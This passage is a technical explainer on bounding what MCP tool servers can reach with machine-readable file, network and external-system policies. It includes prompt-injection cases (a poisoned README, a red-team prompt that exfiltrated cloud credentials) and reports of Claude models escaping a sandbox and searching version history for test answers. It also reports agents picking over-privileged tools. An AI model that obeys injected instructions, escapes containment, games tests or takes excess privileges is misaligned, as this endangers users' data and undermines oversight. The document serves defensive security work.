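# Limiting what AI tool servers can reach: machine-readable policies for files, networks and external systems

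## What a tool server is and why its reach needs a limit

A language model produces text, so it needs another program to read a file, query a database or submit a bug report. That program, called a tool server, offers a set of operations ("tools") and carries them out on request. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before making the next call.

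Agents most often reach their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports fourfold growth within the year. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools from November 2024 to February 2026, in which tools that change something, rather than look something up, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. This shift makes mistakes more serious, because a mistaken write can destroy a file, while a mistaken lookup usually only wastes time.

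### One call, step by step

Docs-helper is a hypothetical tool server that maintains a company's documentation. Its user types a request to check the install guide for broken links and open an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) about any that turn up.

The application the user types into is the host. In the design that the protocol's maintainers set out in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host holds the conversation, coordinates the model and controls which connections exist. Inside it sits one client per server, a connector that talks to docs-helper and to nothing else. The host sends the request to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns the name of a tool and a set of arguments. At this point the host can stop and ask the user for approval; otherwise it hands the request to the client, which sends docs-helper a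 message in JSON-RPC, a text format for calling a function in another program. Without its metadata, the message looks like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "/srv/docs/install.md"}}}
```

Now docs-helper runs its own code for `read_file`, which asks the operating system to open the path. The operating system checks whether the docs-helper process may open it. The contents travel back through the client and host into the model's context, the text the model works from, and the loop repeats. On a later turn, the model calls a tool for opening issues, and docs-helper uses its own access token to connect to GitHub, a hosting service for software projects. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the same chain for a travel-planning assistant.

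The path in that message is a string the model wrote. The model could as easily have written the path of a private key, and the message would have been just as valid. The later checks by the operating system and GitHub don't catch this by themselves, because they test what docs-helper may do and have no record of what the user wanted.

### Local and remote servers

How much docs-helper can do depends first on where it runs. A local server is a subprocess that the client starts on the user's machine and communicates with through standard input and output. Canale and Soulis quote the MCP documentation's warning that such a server "runs with your user account permissions". If the user can open a folder of SSH keys or a payroll spreadsheet, so can the server, even if its tools have nothing to do with either.

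A remote server runs on someone else's machine and takes requests over HTTP. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, it typically serves many clients, while a local one typically serves one. It can't open the user's files directly, but it can use any credentials the user has given it and any access its host machine allows. It is also harder to inspect. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's May 2026 engineering account, points out that a user can read a local tool's code and pin its version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it.

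So a local docs-helper starts with far more access than it needs, and a remote one starts with access that the user can't see.

### Three kinds of limit

The access docs-helper needs is modest. It may read `/srv/docs` and write only to `/srv/docs/out`. It may connect only to `api.github.com` on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, and on GitHub it may open issues only in the repository `acme/docs`. These rules limit files, the network and external systems, and each allows some harm that another has to prevent. The network rule alone would let docs-helper post to any repository its token covers, since all of them share the same address. With only the GitHub rule, it could copy a private key into an issue in `acme/docs`.

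Each of these permissions, here called a capability, allows one kind of operation on a named resource. Together they make up the server's capability bound, the upper limit on what it can do, whatever requests the model sends. A capability policy is a machine-readable file that specifies this bound. An enforcement point is the component outside the model that applies the policy by allowing or refusing each operation.

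The word "capability" has too many meanings. AI researchers mostly use it for a model's abilities. Greater ability doesn't give a model access to more files, though the model may be able to do more with the access it has.

In MCP, capabilities are protocol features. Clients list the features they support in every request, and servers list theirs in response to a discovery call. If docs-helper declares the `tools` capability, the declaration shows that it offers tools but not which directories those tools can open. MCP's Roots feature looked more like a boundary because it let a client tell a server which directories to work in. The July 2026 revision deprecates Roots, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, suggests passing paths as tool parameters or in the server's configuration instead. Neither amounts to a limit, because the model writes the tool parameters and a configuration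 setting restricts a server only if the server's code enforces it.

Linux has capabilities as well. They are the pieces into which the kernel divides the power of the root account, such as the right to change any file's owner. They come with an early example of an upper limit, the capability bounding set, which the Linux manual pages' *capabilities(7)* documents. When a process starts a new program, the kernel takes the capabilities attached to the program's file, strikes out any that are missing from the bounding set, and grants the rest. For a program that starts as root, the rule normally reduces to

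P′(permitted) = P(inheritable) | P(bounding)

where P stands for the process before the new program starts, P′ for the process afterwards, and | joins two sets. Child processes inherit the bounding set, and a capability once dropped from it can't come back into it. A parent process can therefore cap a server before the server's first line of code runs, which is just what a capability bound should do.

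In the formula, the bounding set does not filter the inheritable set, so a capability left in the inheritable set can bypass the upper limit. Anyone who sets such a limit has to check for exceptions like this. The bounding set also restricts only the powers of root. Even without any Linux capabilities, docs-helper could still read every file that its user can read.

### Least privilege, confused deputies and prompt injection

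The argument for limiting what a program can reach is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out design principles that security engineers still use. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted on the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. With agents, it is hard to know in advance which privileges a job will need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on a GitLab issue and then to summarise the same issue. The two tasks need different privileges, and nobody knows which until the user has typed the task. A tool server is easier to limit because its tools are ordinary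 code. Its operator can work out in advance one limit that covers every task, though it will allow somewhat more than any single task needs.

A second old idea concerns programs that act for somebody else. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, and users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The University of Texas lecture slides *25 Confused Deputy* trace the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the administrator. A tool server is in the same position when it holds an administrator's token and takes its arguments from a model. If docs-helper's token works in twenty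 repositories, GitHub will accept a write to any of them, whoever supplied the name. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists the problem as a risk for MCP proxy servers.

The confusion comes from prompt injection, which is text that reaches a model as data or as a request and steers it to serve an attacker. Anthropic's example is a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README, a project's introductory text file, into the model's context. A page under `/srv/docs` could carry the same sort of text. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that filtering out every instruction isn't an option because agents need some of them: an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and it may be right to widen a summary when the page it is reading points to a related issue. Harmful instructions differ from useful ones in their source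 and in how far they change the task, but current agents have poor information about an instruction's source.

### Why the limit has to lie outside the model

Anthropic groups the risks of agents by source: a user may misuse the agent, maliciously or carelessly; the model may take a harmful step that nobody asked for; or an outsider may attack the agent through tools, files or the network. Anthropic is wary of assuming that model error will fade as models improve, because more capable models, though they make fewer mistakes, are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a process can reach) to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

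A limit on reach applies regardless of the cause. If docs-helper can't open the credentials file, it can't leak it, no matter who initiated the attempt.

A person could instead approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way, and the company's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so an attentive user might have approved nearly as many. It is more telling that, according to Anthropic, users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

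The other alternative is to rely on the model to refuse. In February 2026, during an internal red-team exercise (a test in which staff attack their own company's systems), an Anthropic researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's routine request, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction, among ordinary set-up steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

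All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 24 successes don't measure how often phishing works in general. But the defences failed for a reason that does generalise. Anthropic's model-level defences judge actions against the user's intent, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic writes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking outbound connections and putting a file boundary around the credentials.

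Model-level defences are fairly effective against other attacks. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. Given 100 attempts, each adapted to the last, they succeeded around 5–6% of the time. Repetition alone can produce a rise of that size, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would yield at least one success about 9.5% of the time. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user, catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run and blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. These figures date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better, but even a low success rate matters when an attacker can retry easily and needs to succeed only once.

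Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point in terms of the trusted computing base, the part of a system on which its security rests. Operating systems can build on memory protection because it works every time. If it worked only 99% of the time, nobody would build on it, since attackers would look for the remaining 1%. A model's refusals have the same weakness, and no one can prove that a given model will always apply a given rule. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore argue for deterministic enforcement outside the model.

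Outer limits can fail too, mostly because of bugs. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software it used held up, but a proxy it had written itself did not. Limits also don't prevent harm done through permitted actions. For example, docs-helper could open four hundred nonsensical issues in `acme/docs` without breaking any of its rules. Preventing that kind of harm still depends on the model's judgement or a person's.

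### The agent's sandbox may stop short of its tool servers

An agent's sandbox often doesn't contain its tool servers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a sandbox that covers shell commands and the processes they start. It is off by default. Even when it is on, the agent's built-in file tools and local MCP servers run outside it, and the servers have the user's full access. If a user turned the sandbox on and blocked it from reading a credentials folder, shell commands would fail to open the folder, but a docs-helper server could still read everything in it. The documented remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process inside one boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine.

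The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and file system, which could access only the folders the user had chosen to share. Anthropic later gave up part of this isolation by moving local MCP servers onto the user's own machine. Anthropic says the servers were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and that updates to the virtual machine tended to break the software they depended on. Some servers also had to run outside it because they needed to communicate with local processes such as databases.

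The first two reasons concern upkeep, but the third is a conflict between isolation and usefulness that better upkeep would not remove. Still, the move changed what administrators can decide. Anthropic now treats a local server like any other software a user might install, and administrators choose which servers to enable but not which folders each may open. Anthropic adds that tool calls in both products pass through proxies that enforce file and network policy and can inspect results. A proxy in that position can check the call and the result, but not what a local server does in between with the user's full access.

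The protocol doesn't limit a server's reach either. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification lists principles such as user consent and caution with tools, but states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A message format governs what passes between two programs and can't control what either does by itself. The NSA quoted the specification's statement in May 2026 and added its own criticisms: many implementations omit authentication entirely, audit logging is often thin or absent, and a server that users have already approved can often gain new access without anyone approving the change.

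The July 2026 revision tightened the rules on authorization and moved tool names into HTTP headers, where a gateway between client and server can check them with little processing. This helps with calls on their way to a remote server, but it doesn't affect which files the server's process can open once a call arrives. The NSA advises adding the missing controls around the protocol with ordinary measures such as reverse proxies, firewalls and sandboxes, which leaves the work to whoever runs the server.

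## Finding out what a server needs

Before writing a capability policy, an operator needs a list of the files, hosts and outside services the server uses, and what it does with each.

### Drawing up the inventory

The operator starts with a list of the server's tools, which an MCP client can request from the server. The list gives each tool's name, accepted arguments and English description. Next to each tool, the operator writes every resource it touches. Opening a GitHub issue, for example, takes both a network connection and a permission on a repository. The operator then lists reading, writing and deleting separately for each resource, because a server that can only read a page may leak it but can't damage it, while a deletion may be permanent. Last, the operator crosses out whatever the task doesn't need.

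Suppose the hypothetical docs-helper arrives with six tools.

| Tool | What it touches | Operation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | `/srv/docs` | read | keep |
| `write_report` | `/srv/docs/out` | write | keep |
| `delete_file` | `/srv/docs` | delete | strike out |
| `check_url` | any web host | connect | strike out |
| `open_issue` | `api.github.com`, port 443; every repository the token covers | connect, create issues | keep for `acme/docs` only |
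| `close_issue` | the same | connect, change issues | strike out |
| none (start-up) | program files, libraries, GitHub token | read | keep |

The start-up row covers the code and token that docs-helper has to load before it can answer any call. These needs don't come from the tool list, so an operator who lists only tools will write a policy that stops the server from starting.

`check_url` is the hard case because testing links to outside sites would require letting docs-helper connect to any host, and it could then send the documentation to any of them. Without `check_url`, docs-helper can check only the links between its own pages. In this example, the operator accepts that limit and leaves out `check_url`.

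An operator who removes a tool also has to withdraw the permission behind it. If the operator only hides `delete_file` from the model, the docs-helper process can still delete pages, and a bug in another tool could make it do so.

Larger servers offer more unneeded access to remove. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses GitHub's MCP server with a broad access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two of those tools, and neither needs write access.

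### Where the entries come from

The easiest source to consult is the developer's own description, which is usually right. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language-model checker to compare tool descriptions with code across 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. It flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The true number of mismatches is probably lower, because in a test on 400 real tools, the checker wrongly flagged about 8 of the 203 with accurate descriptions. At that rate, roughly a third of its flags across the whole collection would be false alarms.

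The most common mismatch was a description that covered more than the code did, and an inventory copied from it would grant access the server never uses. The side effects that descriptions leave out, about a quarter of the cases, are more worrying. One tool, described as converting a local PDF file to text, uploaded the file to an outside service. Another, described as saving code to a file, also made the file executable. Even an accurate description can be too vague to use. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that a tool's description may mention staging local files without specifying which directories the tool may open.

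Static analysis, which examines code without running it, doesn't depend on the description. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a scanner that looks for code patterns such as a call that starts another program or opens a file for writing. They tested it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. It flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it couldn't yet analyse. Better language support would fix that, but pattern matching also flags harmless code and misses indirect calls. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), ordinary analysers often fail to find where requests enter an MCP server, because developers register tools in many different ways. An address that the program reads from a settings file or computes while running may not appear in the code.

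*Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a paper on small cloud programs that run on demand, warns that static analysis may also infer permissions the developer never meant to grant. Its tool therefore compares the inferred permissions with those the developer declared.

Operators can also run the server and record what it does. Huang and colleagues ran the same nine servers in containers, fed them hostile inputs and logged commands, file access and connections at the kernel level. This method flagged all nine, but all nine were vulnerable, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, despite having quite different flaws, which suggests that the monitor was mostly detecting something they had in common.

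The level at which activity is recorded affects which file reads are visible. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that an agent's own record has one entry per action, so when the agent runs a helper script, the record doesn't show the files the script reads.

The main weakness of observation is that it misses code that never ran. If docs-helper's test pages contain no broken links, it never contacts GitHub, and an inventory based on those runs will lack the network permission. Generalising from a few runs carries the opposite risk of allowing too much. Someone who saw docs-helper open three files in different folders under `/srv` might allow all of `/srv`. *VEPA* (2026) cites work on deriving access rules from sparse logs in which overly permissive rules are a central concern. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses recorded legitimate runs as the bound itself and blocks actions inconsistent with them, so it could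 refuse legitimate actions that the recordings missed.

A language model can read the documentation together with code in any common programming language, but it may overlook a permission or add one the server doesn't need. Since the four sources fail in different ways, an operator learns most from comparing them. If a test run shows docs-helper contacting a host that appears in neither its description nor its code, the operator needs to find out why before adding that host to the inventory.

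### AgentBound's generated manifests

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, tested how well language models draw up such lists. To build a vocabulary for them, they first extracted 16 uses, such as web retrieval and customer support, from 11 papers on AI agents and matched the actions involved to Android's app permissions. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, merged near-duplicates such as precise and approximate location, and added some that desktop programs need, including access to the clipboard and to environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords). This produced 18 capabilities with names like `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.network.client`.

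An AgentBound manifest is a JSON file that lists the capabilities a server needs. For docs-helper, it would list reading files, writing files, making outgoing connections and, if the token is passed in an environment variable, reading environment variables. It wouldn't have to mention `/srv/docs` or `api.github.com`, because the user approves specific directories and addresses when the server runs. A developer can still include ones that never change. The manifest's vocabulary covers the machine's resources, so it has no term for opening issues in one repository, and the operator has to record permissions in outside systems separately.

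Bühler and colleagues took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory of MCP servers, and downloaded 296 of them. For each server, the model gpt-5-mini drafted five manifests from the code and documentation, and the larger gpt-5 merged them into one. Generating the manifests, including a second pass with Android's full permission list, cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. In the generated manifests, 83.1% of servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% environment variables, 74.1% file reading and 49.3% file writing.

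The researchers then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and asked whether they were correct and complete. About 25 replied, of whom 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it when the study ended. The published accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts, so it measures how often developers who reached a verdict accepted the whole manifest. With only 21 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%, and the developers who replied may not be typical.

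Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, spending about 20 minutes on each. The generated manifests agreed with the handwritten ones on 787 of 816 individual capabilities (96.4%), counting 17 per server. Many of these capabilities are easy to judge, since few servers use a camera or Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched completely.

It isn't clear whether the errors mostly granted too much or too little. One developer wanted access limited to particular environment variables, and another pointed out that a server with file-reading permission never read local files. None reported a missing capability, but a developer skimming a list will notice a wrong entry more easily than a missing one. In the manual comparison, Bühler and colleagues count 23 omissions and 6 excess grants. They also report a precision of 0.94 (the share of granted capabilities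 that were right) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of needed capabilities that were granted). If they calculated both from the pooled counts, recall should be lower than precision, because omissions outnumbered excess grants.

Missing permissions are easier to notice than excess ones. If docs-helper has no network access, it fails the first time it tries to open an issue, and somebody looks for the cause. The danger is that they will then allow everything, because that is the quickest fix. An excess permission causes no failure, so nobody has a reason to look for it until an attacker or a mistaken agent uses it. This may be why excess permissions are so common. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite an analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. It is safer to start with a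 list that is slightly too short, provided someone tests the server before people depend on it.

### Agents choose stronger tools than they need

Excess permissions would matter less if agents left them alone. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do. At step *i* of a task, let U_i be the set of tools that could complete the task and that the agent hasn't yet ruled out, and let p(t) be the privilege of tool t. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if

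∃ ℓ ∈ U_i such that p(ℓ) < p(h)

or in words, if a weaker tool that would do the job is still available.

The benchmark has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three weaker and three stronger tools. Any of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because an agent might otherwise have good reason to pick a stronger tool. The weaker tools return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns. Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

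Errors cause much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, moved to one after trying one weaker tool in 13, and did so after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in October 2026 (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). They also ran a version without errors on the three smallest models, and the two Qwen models used a stronger tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of those scenarios. The headline rates therefore describe agents that run into errors, and would overstate how often agents use stronger tools when everything works.

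In another respect, the figures are too low, because the original measure doesn't count the use of a stronger tool once the agent has tried every weaker one, even though a second call to any of them would have succeeded. In the rerun, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on that measure but used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Individual figures also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun.

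Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. When Yang and colleagues trained agents to refuse harmful requests, one model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Direct instruction works better. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues labelled each tool with its privilege and told the model to prefer the least privileged, the largest Qwen model's use of stronger tools fell from 77.2% of scenarios to 39.3%. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools until weaker ones had failed. Targeted training also helps. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model completed tasks safely 34 percentage points more often than its untrained version under the same instructions, though the paper still recommends ordinary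 system controls around it.

When two tools can do the same job, the operator should therefore strike the more powerful one from the inventory. If docs-helper also had a tool for administering whole repositories, a brief GitHub outage might lead the agent to try it.

### One bound per server or one per task

Researchers disagree about whether a bound should stay fixed for each server or narrow with each task.

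The argument for giving a tool server a fixed bound is that the server resembles a phone app more than an agent. An Android app does a limited set of things, so its developer can list the permissions once and a reviewer can check them against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent, which has no fixed program to analyse. A tool server's operator can test the bound and leave it in place, and no text that reaches the model during a task can widen it.

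A bound wide enough for every task is too wide for most of them, which is the case for narrowing it. *SkillScope* (2026) judges an action against the user's task, because an action that one task requires may be unnecessary for another. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led an agent with the broad GitHub token described above to publish its user's private repositories. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that a token limited to reading the one relevant repository would have prevented this, but that the user's next task, fixing a failing build, needs write access. Companies have traditionally given people permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this reason no longer holds for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can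 work out the permissions as it assigns the work.

The dispute is about how well software can determine what a server needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which frontier models, asked to infer permissions, omitted some that the work required and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making such a model stricter or more permissive overall would reduce one error and increase the other.

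Permissions are also harder to predict when the task changes partway through. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that clearing the agent's context before predicting new permissions is secure but discards its work, while keeping the context exposes the prediction to text that an attacker may have written. The system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) asks the user when a task is too vague to authorise a call. This is cautious, but it brings back the approval prompts that Claude Code's users nearly always accepted.

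An operator can use both kinds of bound by placing the narrower one inside the fixed one:

permissions in force = fixed bound ∩ estimate for this task

The server then can't exceed its fixed bound even if the estimate is too broad, but an estimate that is too narrow can block legitimate work.

In the elastic scheme that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose, an agent holds a small baseline of privileges and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a limit its owner sets. Borrowing draws on a budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A request uses more of the budget as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out, all in one session. If φ is the share of that combination the session would have after the request, the amount drawn is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), which gives a factor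 of 1.5 for one of the three elements and 3 for two. The scheme refuses any request that would complete the combination. The proposal leaves open how well this would work in practice. The rerun with privilege labels tested only the visible labels, without a budget, and they mostly delayed the use of stronger tools.

Narrowing helps more when a server's tasks are more varied. It could remove most of the 40-tool GitHub server's access on most days. Docs-helper's fixed bound is already small, so the main gain would be withholding the GitHub token when a user only wants a page summarised.

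## Writing the policy file

An enforcement point needs the information from the inventory in a form that a program can apply. The file below provides this for the hypothetical docs-helper. Its format is invented for illustration and uses YAML, a plain-text notation in which indentation shows what belongs to what. The closest real equivalent is the policy file for OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* documents that file field by field.

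```yaml
# Illustration: invented format, hypothetical server
format: 1
server:
  name: docs-helper
  version: "2.3.1"
  sha256: "<hash of the release file>"
owner: docs-team@acme.example
expires: 2027-03-31
permit:
  files:
    - {path: /srv/docs, modes: [read]}
    - {path: /srv/docs/out, modes: [write]}
    - {path: /opt/docs-helper, modes: [read]}
    - {path: /usr/lib, modes: [read]}
    - {path: /etc/ssl/certs, modes: [read]}
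  network:
    - host: api.github.com
      port: 443
      requests: ["POST /repos/acme/docs/issues"]
  programs: []
  environment: [GITHUB_TOKEN]
  tools:
    - {name: read_file}
    - {name: write_report}
    - name: open_issue
      arguments: {repository: acme/docs}
forbid:
  files:
    - {path: /srv/docs/.env, modes: [read]}
quotas:
  open_issue: {calls: 20, per: day}
  write_report: {megabytes: 50, per: day}
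log:
  refused: all
  allowed: [write_report, open_issue]
```

### The policy line by line

The `format` line gives the format's version, so that an enforcement point can refuse a file it can't read. The `server` lines tie the policy to one release. The hash is a fingerprint computed from the release file. If an update changes docs-helper, the hash stops matching, and the enforcement point won't start the new version until somebody has checked again what access it needs. This works only for servers the operator runs, since only whoever runs a remote server can fingerprint its code.

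The `owner` is responsible for the policy and handles requests to change it. After the `expires` date, the enforcement point refuses everything. The outage is deliberate, because it forces somebody to decide whether docs-helper still needs its access.

Under `files`, a path covers a directory and everything below it. The first two entries define where docs-helper does its work, and the other three let it load its own code and libraries and check GitHub's certificate. The `write` mode lets a server create and overwrite files but not delete them. Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Cowork, where a user can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Blocking deletion protects less than it seems to, since a program can still destroy a page by overwriting it with an empty file. Limiting docs-helper's writes to `/srv/docs/out` protects the original pages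 better.

The `network` entry names a host and a port, and its `requests` line allows only the request that creates an issue in `acme/docs`. Without that line, docs-helper could use every function of GitHub's interface that its token allows. After a security incident with Cowork, Anthropic concluded that putting a domain on an allowlist is better understood as granting access to everything reachable through it.

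The `programs` list is empty, so docs-helper may not start any other programs. `environment` gives the name of the token but not its value, which the host's secret store supplies at start-up, so the team can keep the file in an ordinary code repository without leaking the token.

The `tools` list contains the three tools kept after the inventory. The limit on the `repository` argument checks the value the model supplies, while the `requests` line checks what docs-helper actually sends. The two overlap, but if a bug made docs-helper post to the wrong repository, only the `requests` line would stop it. `read_file` needs no argument limit here because the file rules apply to whatever path the model supplies.

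The `forbid` entry covers `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, in case someone leaves one among the documentation. The quota on `open_issue` would have limited the four hundred nonsensical issues in the earlier example to twenty a day. The `log` entry makes the enforcement point record every refusal and every successful change.

### Deciding a request

The enforcement point treats each attempted operation as a request and compares it with the rules. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, defines the decision for Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS): the request must satisfy at least one permit and no forbid. In symbols, for a request r,

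allow(r) ⇔ (∃ p ∈ Permits: p matches r) ∧ ¬(∃ f ∈ Forbids: f matches r)

A request that matches no permit is denied by default. A request that matches a forbid is also denied, no matter how many permits it matches. Three requests to docs-helper show the possible outcomes.

| Request | Matching permit | Matching forbid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `/srv/docs/install.md` | read `/srv/docs` | none | allow |
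| Read `/srv/docs/.env` | read `/srv/docs` | read `/srv/docs/.env` | refuse |
| Call `open_issue` for `acme/website` | none | none | refuse |

The enforcement point refuses `acme/website` even if nobody anticipated it. One tool call can also produce several requests. For example, `open_issue` needs permission for the tool call and then for the connection, and it fails if either check fails. Quotas need a separate step because the decision depends on how many calls came before.

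The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Claude Code's sandbox settings work differently. When two rules about reading overlap, the one with the narrower path applies, so a user can block the whole home directory and reopen one project inside it. This is convenient, but anyone who can add a narrow rule can undo part of a broad prohibition, whereas with the formula above they would have to edit the prohibition itself.

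A forbid can also fail to match a request that its author meant to block. Docker uses Cedar to control the tool calls that pass through its gateway. According to Docker's *MCP policy reference*, a rule that depends on a missing argument doesn't match. The request is then denied by default if the rule was its only permit, but a forbid that doesn't match can't block it. Suppose an operator permits `open_issue` in general and forbids it for any repository other than `acme/docs`. A call with no repository argument would match the permit but not the forbid, so it would be allowed. It is safer to put the limit in the permit, as docs-helper's policy does.

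### Empty lists, wildcards and unclear entries

An empty list can mean "allow nothing" or "no restriction". In docs-helper's policy, it always means "allow nothing". An empty network list means the same in capgate, an early-stage compiler that turns a list of permissions into sandbox settings, according to the README on Pkg Stats' *capgate* page. OpenShell rejects an empty list in its request rules, so the policy's author has to ask for full access explicitly or remove the line.

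Docker's documentation is inconsistent about web-request rules with an empty list of methods. *Policy concepts* says such a rule covers every available method, while *Organization network access policies* says it fails validation. The latter page also says that an empty list of paths matches every path. An administrator who clears both fields to switch the rule off would at best get a validation error and at worst a rule that still covers every method.

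Wildcard rules also vary between formats. In Docker's file rules, `/data/*` covers only the direct children of `/data`, and `/data/**` covers everything below it. OpenShell's schema reference says that either form can cross a slash in a web path, but NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* says that `*` matches a single segment. The two pages may describe different releases. The difference affects patterns such as `/repos/*/issues`, because GitHub's paths have two segments where the star is, an owner and a repository. The pattern matches every repository's issues if `*` can cross a slash, and none if it can't. Docs-helper's format avoids the problem by having no wildcards.

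Some entries can be read in two ways. An IPv6 address contains colons, and a colon also separates an address from a port, so `::1:443` could mean port 443 at the address `::1`, or the whole string could be an address. When Claude Code finds such an entry in a deny list, it blocks every valid reading. In an allow list, it uses the address-and-port reading if that parses cleanly and may otherwise drop the entry. Both rules favor less access when an entry is ambiguous. However, a deny entry with no valid reading blocks nothing. Users can find ambiguous entries with a diagnostic command and fix them by putting the address in brackets, as in `[::1]:443`.

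Docker's file rules have a similar problem. The policy engine doesn't expand environment variables, so a rule for `$HOME/**` matches nothing. In an allow rule, users soon notice the mistake because the folder won't open, but in a deny rule it leaves the home directory unprotected without causing an error.

Rejecting the whole file is safer for a tool server. capgate does this with relative paths and invalid ports, and it has no warning mode. A typo then stops the server from starting, which is annoying but easy to notice. This approach suits an interactive tool like Claude Code less well, because one bad entry would interrupt a developer's work.

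### What existing formats can express

No single format among those below covers everything in the docs-helper policy.

Each of Docker's network and filesystem rules has a name, an action, a list of resources and a decision to allow or deny. A network rule can name `api.github.com:443`, and a web-request rule can add a method and path. According to Docker, a plain network permission allows every method and path on the host, so a docs-helper policy should contain only the narrower web-request rule. Filesystem rules control which folders on the host machine a sandbox may mount. An organization assigns its policies to everyone or to particular teams, and the rules have no field for a single server, so the limits meant for docs-helper would also cover the team's other sandboxes.

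**Cedar rules for MCP.** These do distinguish servers and tools. The following illustration permits docs-helper to open issues in one repository:

```
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"docs-helper" &&
  resource.name == "open_issue" &&
  context has args && context.args has repository &&
  context.args.repository == "acme/docs"
};
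```

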